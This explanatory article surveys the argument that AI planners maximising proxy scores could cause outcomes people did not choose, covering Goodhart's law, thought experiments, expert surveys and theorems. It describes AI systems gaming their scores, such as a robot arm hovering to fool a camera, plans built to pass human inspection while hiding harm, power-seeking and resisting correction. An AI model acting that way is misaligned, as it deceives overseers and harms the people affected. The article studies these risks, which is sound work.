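# Why AI planners that rank possible futures by their own criteria could bring about outcomes people did not choose

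## How a planner ranks futures, and the argument for concern

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that predicts the results of possible plans, scores them and selects the best-scoring plan, either to recommend it or to carry it out. Chess programs and route finders do this within narrow limits. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, worry about planners whose plans affect more, such as a company's software, a city's roads or an economy. They argue that the score only approximates what people value, so a more capable planner may find futures that score well but are bad, and may gain power or resist correction while pursuing them. Thought experiments, theorems, philosophical argument, controlled experiments and observation of systems in use each support a different part of this argument.

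### The planner's loop

A planner generates candidate plans, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and selects the plan whose outcome scores best. An outcome here means a future state or course of the world that a plan could produce.

Suppose a city wants a planner to improve its traffic and tells it to make the average journey as short as possible. Residents make 80,000 short trips a day, of 20 minutes each, and 20,000 long trips from the outer suburbs, of 60 minutes each. The average is 28 minutes. The planner comes up with three plans and predicts what each would do:

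| Plan | Predicted outcome | Trips a day | Average journey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retime the traffic lights | Short trips take 19 minutes, long ones 56 | 100,000 | 26.4 minutes |
| Add bus lanes | Short trips take 18 minutes, long ones 50 | 100,000 | 24.4 minutes |
| Close the suburbs' ramps to the ring road | Short trips take 18 minutes; 16,000 long trips cease and the other 4,000 take 75 | 84,000 | 20.7 minutes |

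The planner picks the ramp closure. Its predictions and arithmetic are correct. The average falls because most of the suburban drivers stop driving and are no longer counted. If all 20,000 had kept driving for 75 minutes, the average would have risen to 29.4, worse than doing nothing. The bad choice resulted from the longer list of plans. With only the first two to compare, the planner would have chosen the bus lanes, and the residents would probably have been content.

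True utility is how good an outcome is by the standards of the people the planner should serve. The proxy is the score the planner maximises, which stands in for true utility but matches it imperfectly. In this example, the proxy is the average journey time with its sign reversed. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for high-scoring options, for instance how many plans it compares. Proxy failure, also known as Goodhart's law, occurs when maximising a proxy makes true utility fall or end up lower than it need have. People can cause it too. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a university department that maximises its publication count. Research improves at first, but then the staff flood the journals with variations on the same paper. When an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking.

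Real predictions are uncertain, so a planner has to weigh outcomes by their probability. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write the loop in a general form. They speak of policies instead of plans, a policy being a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. Write ρ(o | π) for the probability that policy π leads to outcome o, and r̂(o) for the proxy score of that outcome. The agent then selects the policy that maximises

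Σ ρ(o | π) · r̂(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. To find out how well the policy serves people, replace r̂ with r*, the true utility, and compute the sum again. A policy can come top on the first sum and do badly on the second.

The function r̂ is a consequentialist objective, meaning that it scores only the outcome, whatever actions led to it. This is useful to designers because, as Marklund and colleagues point out, someone could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Developers can instead score the actions themselves, as they do when they train a system to imitate people, but the system is then less likely to find a method that nobody has thought of.

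Limiting a planner to recommendations makes less difference than it seems to, because it still runs the same search with the same score. The only safeguard is what people can see in the plan when they read it. If the traffic planner sends its ranking to the council, a councillor may ask why the suburbs have gone quiet before any ramp is closed. If it controls the ramps itself, the closure is the first sign of trouble. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), makes this point about "oracles", which are systems that answer questions instead of acting. It notes that many proposals for using oracles have them draw up plans for people to carry out.

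Scores, too, come from different sources. A programmer can write one by hand. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest counting the tests that the code passes. Developers can also have the system learn the score. They show people pairs of results, record which one each person prefers, and train a neural network to predict the choices. The network then serves as a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would rate an output. A reward model can capture things that no programmer would manage to write down, but it is still a proxy. It is trained on a finite number of choices between results that people were shown, and the planner may use it to score outcomes unlike any those people saw.

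### The argument in five premises

Writers on the subject state the argument in different ways and seldom in full. Laid out as premises, it runs as follows.

1. Capable AI systems will select plans by their predicted outcomes. The support is mostly philosophical, about what competence at hard tasks requires, and some researchers doubt that AI systems plan this way. Observation of trained systems bears on it as well.

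2. The score will be a proxy. Everyday experience with test scores and GDP supports this, and so do thought experiments about wishes that come true to the letter. Theorems can add an estimate of how much information people would have to supply to make a score safe.

3. Stronger search widens the gap between the proxy and true utility. Theorems give conditions under which this must happen. Controlled experiments, in which researchers train a system on a proxy and track a better measure alongside it, can show whether it does happen and how soon.

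4. Many different scores favour gaining power and avoiding correction. A final goal is one wanted for itself, and an instrumental goal is one wanted because it helps to reach something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as survival, resources and influence. Here the evidence is philosophical argument, theorems about idealised agents, and experiments on language models.

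5. People may not notice, or may not be able to intervene in time. This depends on the people as much as on the planner. Experiments on human judges bear on it, as do incidents with systems in use. So does work on making systems corrigible, which means that they let people correct, retrain or switch them off without resisting or manipulating the choice.

The first three premises are enough to predict bad plans, but a council that closes the wrong ramps can open them again. The last two are needed to predict mistakes that people cannot undo. Someone who rejects instrumental convergence therefore still has reason to expect proxy failure, and an experiment that demonstrates proxy failure does little to show that a system would resist changes to its plan. Because each premise describes a tendency, the argument supports only the conclusion that capable planners could bring about outcomes people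 did not choose. How likely that is depends on how often each tendency holds in the systems people build.

Arbital's article shows how much the first premise requires. A chess program that searches far ahead chooses moves by their consequences, but it considers only consequences on the board. People link one domain to another, as when a player makes a move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, and uses the prize money to buy a car to fetch the milk. The worry concerns machines that can follow chains like that. The article also allows for systems that make no explicit forecasts. A program that has learned to play the video game Pong may just repeat what won before, and its moves will look like a planner's as long as the game stays the same.

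### Where the argument came from

Much of the argument for concern is older than the technology. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published it in *Science* as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Checkers programs of the time could, after ten to twenty hours of learning, beat their programmers. Wiener took this as proof that a machine can escape its maker's effective control without being cleverer overall.

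Wiener then imagined a learning machine controlling the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so its makers would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival, which would be a proxy failure with a hand-written score. A more ordinary example is a bottle factory whose program aims at maximum productivity. The program can bankrupt the owner by making bottles the factory can't sell before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

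Wiener worried about the delay as much as the wrong target. People steer by feedback, and if a machine runs through its data faster than they can follow, they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. He concluded that anyone who uses such a machine had better make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it". The essay contains the second and fifth premises nearly in their modern form. It offers only an analogy for the fourth. Wiener wrote that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," and gave the example of the clever Greek slave who came to dominate a duller Roman master.

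Half a century later, in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered a mechanism for the fourth premise when he argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined a similar claim with the orthogonality thesis, which in the wording of *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) "holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal". If the thesis is right, nobody can count on a system's goals to improve as it gets smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who helped found Arbital, had been arguing since the 2000s that human values have many parts, and that a powerful system whose goal left out just one of them could produce a worthless future.

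The best-known short version of the argument is by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He made it in a comment on *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay published on the website Edge in November 2014. In the essay, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a kind of religion and said the danger lay in the devices that act on the physical world, whoever or whatever directs them. Russell's comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable even though it is exactly what they asked for.

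A maximiser gives no weight to anything outside its objective. If giving up a little of something outside the objective yields a little more of something inside it, the maximiser makes the trade, and keeps making it until nothing is left to give up. In the traffic example, the planner trades away the suburban trips. Russell's "often" is necessary because the variables may not compete. Neth describes a case in which the choice that maximises the proxy also maximises true utility.

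### How AI researchers rated it

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about Russell's argument. Respondents read a text that locates the concern in the ability to make high-quality decisions, not in "spooky emergent consciousness". According to the text, the system's utility function may not match human values, any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, and unconstrained variables tend to go to extremes. The text covers most of the argument but does not address whether people would notice and step in.

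For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues answered questions in October of that year. Asked whether the argument points at an important problem, 1,322 of them replied:

| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Not a real problem | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 9% |
| A moderately important problem | 32% |
| A very important problem | 41% |
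| Among the most important problems in the field | 13% |

Most also thought the problem was harder (36%) or much harder (21%) than other problems in AI. Fewer (31%) thought working on it was more valuable than working on other problems, while 30% thought it was less valuable and 39% thought it was equally valuable.

These ratings are well above those of the first round, in 2016. According to AI Impacts, about two thirds of respondents in that round thought the problem at least moderately important, compared with 86% in 2023. The table of answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) shows that a third thought it harder than other problems and about 8% thought it more valuable to work on. In 2023, those shares were 57% and 31%. Part of the change may come from the sample, because the organisers drew on two publication venues in the earlier rounds and six in 2023.

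Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, so people interested in the subject could have skewed the result. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of such machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or something like it as the whole group, 5%. This eases the worry about the extinction question, but only indirectly about the question on Russell's argument.

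No later figures on Russell's argument have appeared. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but Grace still described its results as "coming soon" in the FAQ, and the April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* relies on the 2023 round. In a newer survey on a different question, more than half of the AI researchers who responded favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. People can hold that view for many reasons unrelated to planners.

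Other answers from 2023 address the separate premises more directly. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Only 20% gave better than even odds that users in 2028 could know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. But of the eleven traits in the survey, respondents judged "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only one with a median answer below even odds.

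## Thought experiments about literal wishes and attractive plans

Most of the surveyed researchers think AI systems will find unexpected ways to achieve goals. These may be good, but three thought experiments describe how they could be terrible. In two, a system carries out an instruction literally. In the third, it only shows people possible futures and lets them choose.

### The wish device

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a stated condition holds. The device has no mind and doesn't understand English, but it has scanners, so the person identifies the mother with a photograph and sets the device to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and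 throws her body into the air.

The device works by changing probabilities. The user gives each possible outcome a chance of being reset, and the chance of ending up with outcome o is then proportional to

p(o) · (1 − r(o)),

where p(o) is the outcome's ordinary probability and r(o) its reset probability. If heads has a reset probability of 99% and tails 1%, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100.

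A badly worded wish is likely to cause this disaster only if the optimisation pressure is also strong, meaning that a future's chance of surviving rises steeply with distance. For a machine that pays out money, Yudkowsky suggests settings that make a future with a $100 payout ten times as likely to survive as one with a $10 payout. Suppose the user sets distance in the same proportional way. If firefighters would carry the mother 50 metres away in one future in ten, and an explosion would throw her 200 metres in one future in a million, the rescue is still 25,000 times as likely as the explosion. For the explosion to be likelier, a future at 200 metres would have to be more than 100,000 times as likely to survive as one at 50.

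The Outcome Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it makes a reset almost certain, which should rule out futures the user would hate. In the story, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam kills them before they can press it. Not pressing the button is only a proxy for having no regrets, and a user who dies first doesn't press it either.

Suppose the user forbids explosions, and the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could forbid that too, but each new rule covers only a case that somebody has thought of. The user cares about her life, her health and her state of mind, and also about what is sacrificed to save her. They would give up the family dog, but not another person. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." That is too strong for a device with gentle settings, which mostly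 returns what would have happened anyway, but it is more plausible for one that searches every physically possible future for the highest score.

Yudkowsky suggests that people overlook such outcomes because they never consider plans they would find abhorrent. The essay supports this with an example from biology that, unlike the burning building, happened. Some early biologists expected that selection for small populations would produce animals that bred less. When researchers imposed that selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism, especially of immature females. Selection, which has no mind, had met a simple criterion in a way the experts had not thought of.

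### A cure for cancer, as fast as possible

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asking for speed seems humane, since cancer kills about nine million people a year. Within hours, the system has read the biomedical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test them.

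Here the stated goal, a cure for cancer, is something people really do want, whereas the user of the Outcome Pump chose a poor measure of rescue. The problem is that the request leaves out the health of the eight billion people used as experimental subjects, which makes their health one of Russell's unconstrained variables.

To induce tumours in everyone within weeks, a system would need access to everyone, and nobody could be in a position to stop it. Russell has therefore assumed the fifth premise, that people fail to intervene, in order to illustrate the second and third. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) nevertheless concludes that a highly competent machine, combined with people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly, is all it takes "to assure catastrophe". The cancer example supports only the claim that this combination could cause catastrophe. Russell's 2014 comment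 was more accurate in saying only "often".

### Futures that pass inspection

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that letting people look at a plan before anyone carries it out may also fail as a precaution.

Armstrong begins with a superintelligent AI that is malicious but tightly constrained. It can only design future worlds and present them for inspection, each with a plan for bringing it about. If people approve a world, the plan will work exactly as described, so the AI can do harm only through its choice of worlds to present. It designs one that looks strange at first but more and more wonderful as people study it, until they feel that it has taught them something about their own values. It puts suffering in the parts that are too complex for them to examine. Armstrong calls this a siren world.

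A horrible future could look good to the people inspecting it, because their criteria are far simpler than the future itself. Armstrong counts as criteria everything that people bring to the task: their values, the questions they would ask, the statistics they would compute and their tricks for finding out what is really going on. Many futures would look equally good by these criteria but differ enormously in everything else, and some of them would be horrible.

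Armstrong then drops the malicious AI, which he used only to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, an unrestricted search through possible futures will come across them, no matter who runs it or how good their intentions are.

Armstrong accepts that good worlds may outnumber siren worlds, since it is easier to be happy than to be miserable and pretend, and a siren world needs both the misery and the machinery to hide it. But Armstrong points to another danger, the marketing world, which does extremely well at passing inspection. A marketing world need not hide any evil, but because the search selects for nothing except passing inspection, it may be terrible in every other respect. Armstrong compares two superintelligences competing for the top score on some scale that an outside observer uses. One has a population of happy people whom it leaves mostly free. The other has human-like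 puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. The puppets can display whatever the scale measures all the time, while free and happy people have other things to do. Marketing worlds therefore rank highest, with the good worlds somewhere below.

Adding more checks does not remove the problem. If people filter the worlds by a summary score, run automated tests on those that remain and then inspect the finalists, the search will favour worlds that pass all three checks. The same would happen if the city council's traffic planner ranked plans by predicted approval. It would rank a report that led a councillor to ask about the quiet suburbs below one that did not. Better checks can change which plans rank highest, and may make a deceptive plan harder to construct, but only perfect criteria would remove the problem completely, and anyone who had those could have used them as the score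 from the start.

Armstrong's remedies all weaken the search. People could define an acceptable world and choose at random among those that qualify or, as a reader suggested, take the first one they find. They could also rank a limited sample, but its size is hard to choose. A thousand random worlds would almost certainly include neither a marketing world nor a good one, and Armstrong guesses that finding a good one would take at least a trillion.

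A more practical proposal is to consider only the futures that real decisions could produce. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices give 2²⁵ possible futures, or about 33.6 million, which is few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them. An acceptable future probably is among them, because the choices are ones people already think are important. Some of the choices might be about which AI systems to switch on, and Armstrong adds the crucial condition that none of those systems may itself be optimising for the inspection criteria.

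Commenters objected that Armstrong had not shown why top-scoring worlds should be worse than others. Some high-scoring worlds will be good, as will some acceptable worlds in general. If the score is unrelated to true utility within the acceptable set, picking the top scorer is on average no worse than picking at random. The world with the highest score may well not be the one with the highest utility, but that does not make it worse than average.

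Armstrong replied that the issue is whether a sample contains even one siren or marketing world, because that world will win. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. The expected numbers are then:

| Worlds searched | Acceptable worlds | Siren or marketing worlds | Likely winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁰² | 100 | 10⁻¹⁸ | An acceptable world |
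| 10¹²¹ | 10²¹ | 10 | A siren or marketing world |

The two rows have the same proportions and differ only in the size of the search. Taking the first world that passes is safer still, because the chance that it is a siren or marketing world is about 1 in 10²⁰, however long the search goes on.

This explains why a larger search could be worse, but it does not fully answer the objection. Armstrong's frequencies are invented, and the reply assumes that a bad world always outscores a good one. The contest with the puppets supports that assumption only when seeming good and being good compete for the same resources, so the objection stands when they do not. One commenter also pointed out that a random choice among plausible futures already draws on human values, since a future is more plausible if people would work to bring it about. This may largely explain why Armstrong's 25 choices look safe.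 Formal results have since replaced some of this guesswork with explicit conditions on how hard a planner may search.

### Would a system that understands people be so literal?

The main objection to all three cases is that nobody builds such machines any more. Yudkowsky's user had to express a wish as a distance, but users now give instructions to language models in ordinary words. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that language agents "bypass" the problem of a badly specified reward. These agents are programs that repeatedly call a language model to record observations, form plans and act on them, and they store their goals and plans as readable sentences.

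In their example, researchers wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, but rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent would be given the instruction "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and its model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it. Designers could also write limits in plain language, such as "Do not harm humans".

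*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) applies the point to Russell's story. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies. When Thorstad asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused, saying that the purpose was to save lives and end suffering. The exchange is good evidence that the model did not take the instruction literally, but weaker evidence about planners. Thorstad named the terrible plan and asked for an opinion of it, whereas Russell's system finds the plan by comparing millions of options and keeping the fastest. Thorstad claims only that nobody has shown misalignment growing to the scale that Russell imagines, not that every error has been ruled out.

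The standard reply is that a system can know what people value without being motivated by it. In a note added to the essay in 2024, Yudkowsky denies ever having argued that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. The Outcome Pump is not an AI, and the point concerns how much a system's goals would have to include for it to grant wishes safely. Understanding people improves the planner's predictions, but the planner still ranks futures by its score. A traffic planner could predict suburban residents' anger in detail and close the ramps anyway, because average journey time does not measure anger. The 2017 research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, compares this to the way people do not give up contraception when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

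Language models have shown a harmless gap between understanding a request and fulfilling it. For about a year, one user regularly asked ChatGPT for a poem that did not rhyme and got rhyming verses. The model could nonetheless explain what rhyme is and identify the rhyming words in its own poem. An older model without the same training on human feedback wrote unrhymed verse when asked.

Matthew Barnett's essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) accepts the distinction and still objects. Barnett separates the task of writing down a function that judges outcomes roughly as people do from the task of making a system pursue what the function favours. Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers had described both as hard, and that GPT-4 makes the first much easier because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good or bad and get an answer about as sound as an average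 person's. GPT-4 also generally does what users mean, so it acts on its understanding of them. Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitting that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well so early. This matters because an older argument held that AI would understand people only after its makers had fixed its goals, too late to help choose them.

Barnett is right about Yudkowsky's case. A model that can tell a rescue from an explosion would score outcomes far better than a measure of distance does. But Barnett's standard is the judgement of an ordinary person, and the inspectors in Armstrong's case are ordinary people. A function can match their judgement on nearly every outcome they will ever meet and still be wrong about the few that a powerful search ranks highest. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a small real example, a robot arm that won human approval by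 hovering between the camera and the ball it was supposed to grasp. With either a person or a language model as the judge, much depends on whether the planner asks about a few sensible plans or searches for whatever the judge would rate highest.

A goal written in English affects a language agent only through the model that interprets it. Developers produced that model by training it on scores, so the agent's aims may come partly from that training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model could hardly pursue aims of its own, since nobody tells it that its answers drive an agent, its weights do not change while the agent runs, and any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, which people can read. This defence is weaker if developers have trained the model on agents' tasks, because that training can shape both what it knows about its role and how it acts. Goldstein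 and Kirk-Giannini also suggest having a second model grade each plan for danger. That would catch many bad plans, though in Armstrong's terms it is one more check for a plan to pass.

Thought experiments can show that an outcome is possible under stated assumptions and describe a mechanism precisely enough for others to test it or prove theorems about it. They can't be used to estimate how probable the outcome is, because the storyteller chooses how hard the system searches, how common bad plans are and whether anyone steps in. Critics who put numbers on the danger also have to rely on judgement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which implies about a 10% chance of catastrophe through loss of control if someone builds artificial general intelligence, AI that can pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They argue that language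 agents make two steps on the way to catastrophe "very substantially" less likely and a third moderately so. Their argument gives a 0.05% chance of catastrophe if that means cuts of 90% for each of the first two steps and 50% for the third, but 1.9%, almost forty times as high, if it means cuts of 50% and 25%.

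## Theorems on maximising an incomplete measure of value

Russell remarked that a maximiser often drives neglected variables to extreme values. This claim can be proved or refuted once someone specifies the variables and how they compete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) specifies both for a planner whose score omits some of the things people care about. Its theorems support the argument's third premise, that stronger search widens the gap between the proxy and true utility, but only under conditions that later authors have disputed and revised.

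### Attributes that compete for resources

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. True utility rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Raising any attribute uses more resources, which are finite, so only states within a fixed budget are possible. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The designers give the planner a proxy that depends on fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each of those. The planner then changes the world gradually, within the budget, until the proxy is as high as possible.

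According to Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute were still above its bound. The planner could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the state was not final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four numbers to sum to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers use A + B as the proxy.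 Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the platform starts out strong on diversity and well-being:

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| True utility back where it began | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
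| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the planner has spare resources and can raise A and B without lowering C or D. Once those run out, it has to take resources from C and D. For a while this still increases true utility, because the squares mean that a high attribute takes a lot of resources to maintain and a low one takes few to raise. After (5, 5, 5, 5), the trades lower true utility, and they get worse. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86.

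In Theorem 2, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that losses can be made arbitrarily large if and only if, for every level u, the affordable states with true utility of at least u form a compact set when the lower bounds are ignored. Roughly, compactness here means that a change that goes far enough in any direction makes the world either unaffordable or worse than u. Losses can be made arbitrarily large if, for any proxy that leaves something out and any level u, however low, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or below, provided that a missing attribute has a low enough bound.

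The recommender can't illustrate losses without limit. A sum of squares makes −6 as expensive as 6, so the planner gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. A smaller example from Neth works better. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

If beauty (y) cannot fall below 0, the planner ends at y = 0 with happiness (x) at 4.25. If the bound is −100 instead, it ends at y = −100 and x = 4.32, giving up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness.

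### When people end up worse off

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the guarantee depends on how low the bounds are. In the happiness example with both bounds at 0, maximising x lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 when the start is (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 when the start is (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether the planner harms or helps people.

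The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes any true utility function with a lower bound. Every feasible state is at least as good as that bound, so the set of feasible states at or above it is the whole feasible set, which extends downwards without limit and is therefore not compact. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks states the same way, and the planner goes to the same corner and does the same kind of harm, but compactness no longer holds.

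Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance requires that in every possible state where true utility is highest, at least one missing attribute is above its bound. If this condition holds, the planner never reaches the best state, by Theorem 1. Actual Balance requires that some missing attribute is above its bound at the start, and that every possible state with that attribute at its bound is worse than the start. When it holds, the planner leaves people worse off than if they had never switched it on. In the happiness example, the best state is (3.32, 3.32), so Minimal Balance holds wherever the planner starts. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails from (2, 2).

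The two conditions correspond to two measures of loss. Maximising the proxy leaves true utility 2.4 below that of the best possible state from either start. Compared with the start, true utility falls by 1.75 from (3, 3) and rises by 0.25 from (2, 2). Neth uses the first measure to decide whether a proxy is worth having. If finding out and maximising true utility would use up less than 2.4 in utility, people should do that instead.

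Actual Balance is a better condition than compactness, but it is stricter than the argument needs. In the recommender example, the planner lowers people's utility from 16 to 14.1, yet the condition fails because a platform with no diversity can reach 17.3 if the other three attributes are each at 5.77. Theorem 1 drives all the attributes missing from the measure down together, so the argument requires only that every possible state with all of them at their lower bounds is worse than the starting state.

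The balance conditions are plausible where the attributes missing from the proxy matter a good deal and have not already collapsed, but they do not hold everywhere. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. The planner ends at (0, 5), which is also the best state for people, because each unit of x they lose makes room for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Neth also stresses that the results describe only where the planner ends up, not how fast it gets there. A planner that stopped halfway might have only made people better off.

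### Proxies that pass a test

A proxy may also be slightly wrong even if it takes everything into account. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers researchers who train a system until its score, g, is close to true utility, f, according to some test, and then let it optimise the world.

An optimiser with power k starts from a probability distribution over states and shifts probability towards those with a high score, g, as k increases. In the limit, all the probability lies within any chosen distance of the top score, however small. The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A score is η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and starting distribution, expected true utility ends up at η or below as k grows without limit. If η is the lowest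 possible true utility, the score is called catastrophic.

Theorem 4.1 covers a world with a finite number of states, N. True utility, f, and the score both take values from 0 to 1. People do not rate all states alike, and they rate none as perfect. A score passes the test if it disagrees with f in at most a share β of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic score can pass exactly when β is at least 1/N. If β is smaller, only f itself passes. Their catastrophic score is a copy of f with the value of the worst state changed to 1. If people rate m states as perfect, the score must differ from f in those states too, so the threshold rises to (m + 1)/N, as long as f takes at least three different values.

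In the paper's example, a planner controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. True utility is 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. The catastrophic score matches true utility for the first three settings but gives the crash a 1. With a Boltzmann optimiser that starts from equal chances, expected true utility is 0.50 at k = 0. At k = 10 it falls to 0.26, and the chance of a crash is 70%. At k = 50 the chance of a crash is 99%. With 20 such switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, and a score that was wrong about only one of them could still be catastrophic.

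The share of disagreements can also overstate the danger. A score that added 0.05 to all four railway values would differ from true utility everywhere and fail the test, but it would lead to the same choice of setting. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that a proxy off by a constant ranks options exactly as the true reward does, so searching harder does no harm. Errors matter when they make the search more likely to select the options they affect.

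Most real quantities vary continuously, and a test can allow for small differences. Cross and colleagues therefore also consider states that are points in an n-dimensional cube, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a closed space. A score now passes if, at a randomly sampled state, the chance that it differs from true utility by more than α is less than β. For any continuous true utility function and any positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic score passes. The proof constructs one by slightly lowering the highest values of f and adding a spike at the worst state, narrow enough that the samples almost never hit it.

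Their third result returns to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's attributes. The score now includes all of them and rises with each, but it may trade them off differently from people. Maximising such a score always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the range of possible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic score of this kind exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. In their example, a restaurant's planner scores both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. If its trade-off favours meals strongly enough, it buys the cheapest ingredients and gives up satisfaction entirely.

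The recommender shows how much the trade-offs can matter. Maximising a weighted sum of all four attributes that counts ad revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the others leads to a true utility of about 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving two attributes out. But maximising a score that rises with every attribute could not lead to the worst state, (0, 0, 0, 0), because that state is not on the frontier.

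### Would training produce such a proxy?

Cross and colleagues concede that they have shown only that catastrophic scores exist, and that the one with the spike is not particularly natural. Estimating how likely training is to produce a catastrophic score would require knowing how likely it is to produce each possible score. They consider assuming that simpler scores are more probable, but which scores count as simple depends on the language used to write them down.

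Many errors in specifying a measure of value are mild, even under strong optimisation. For example, a recommender that gave A and B only twice the weight of C and D would end at a true utility of 19.0, well above the start and close to the maximum of 20. Thorstad accepts that some misspecification is likely but asks for a separate argument that it would become large enough to be dangerous. A system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

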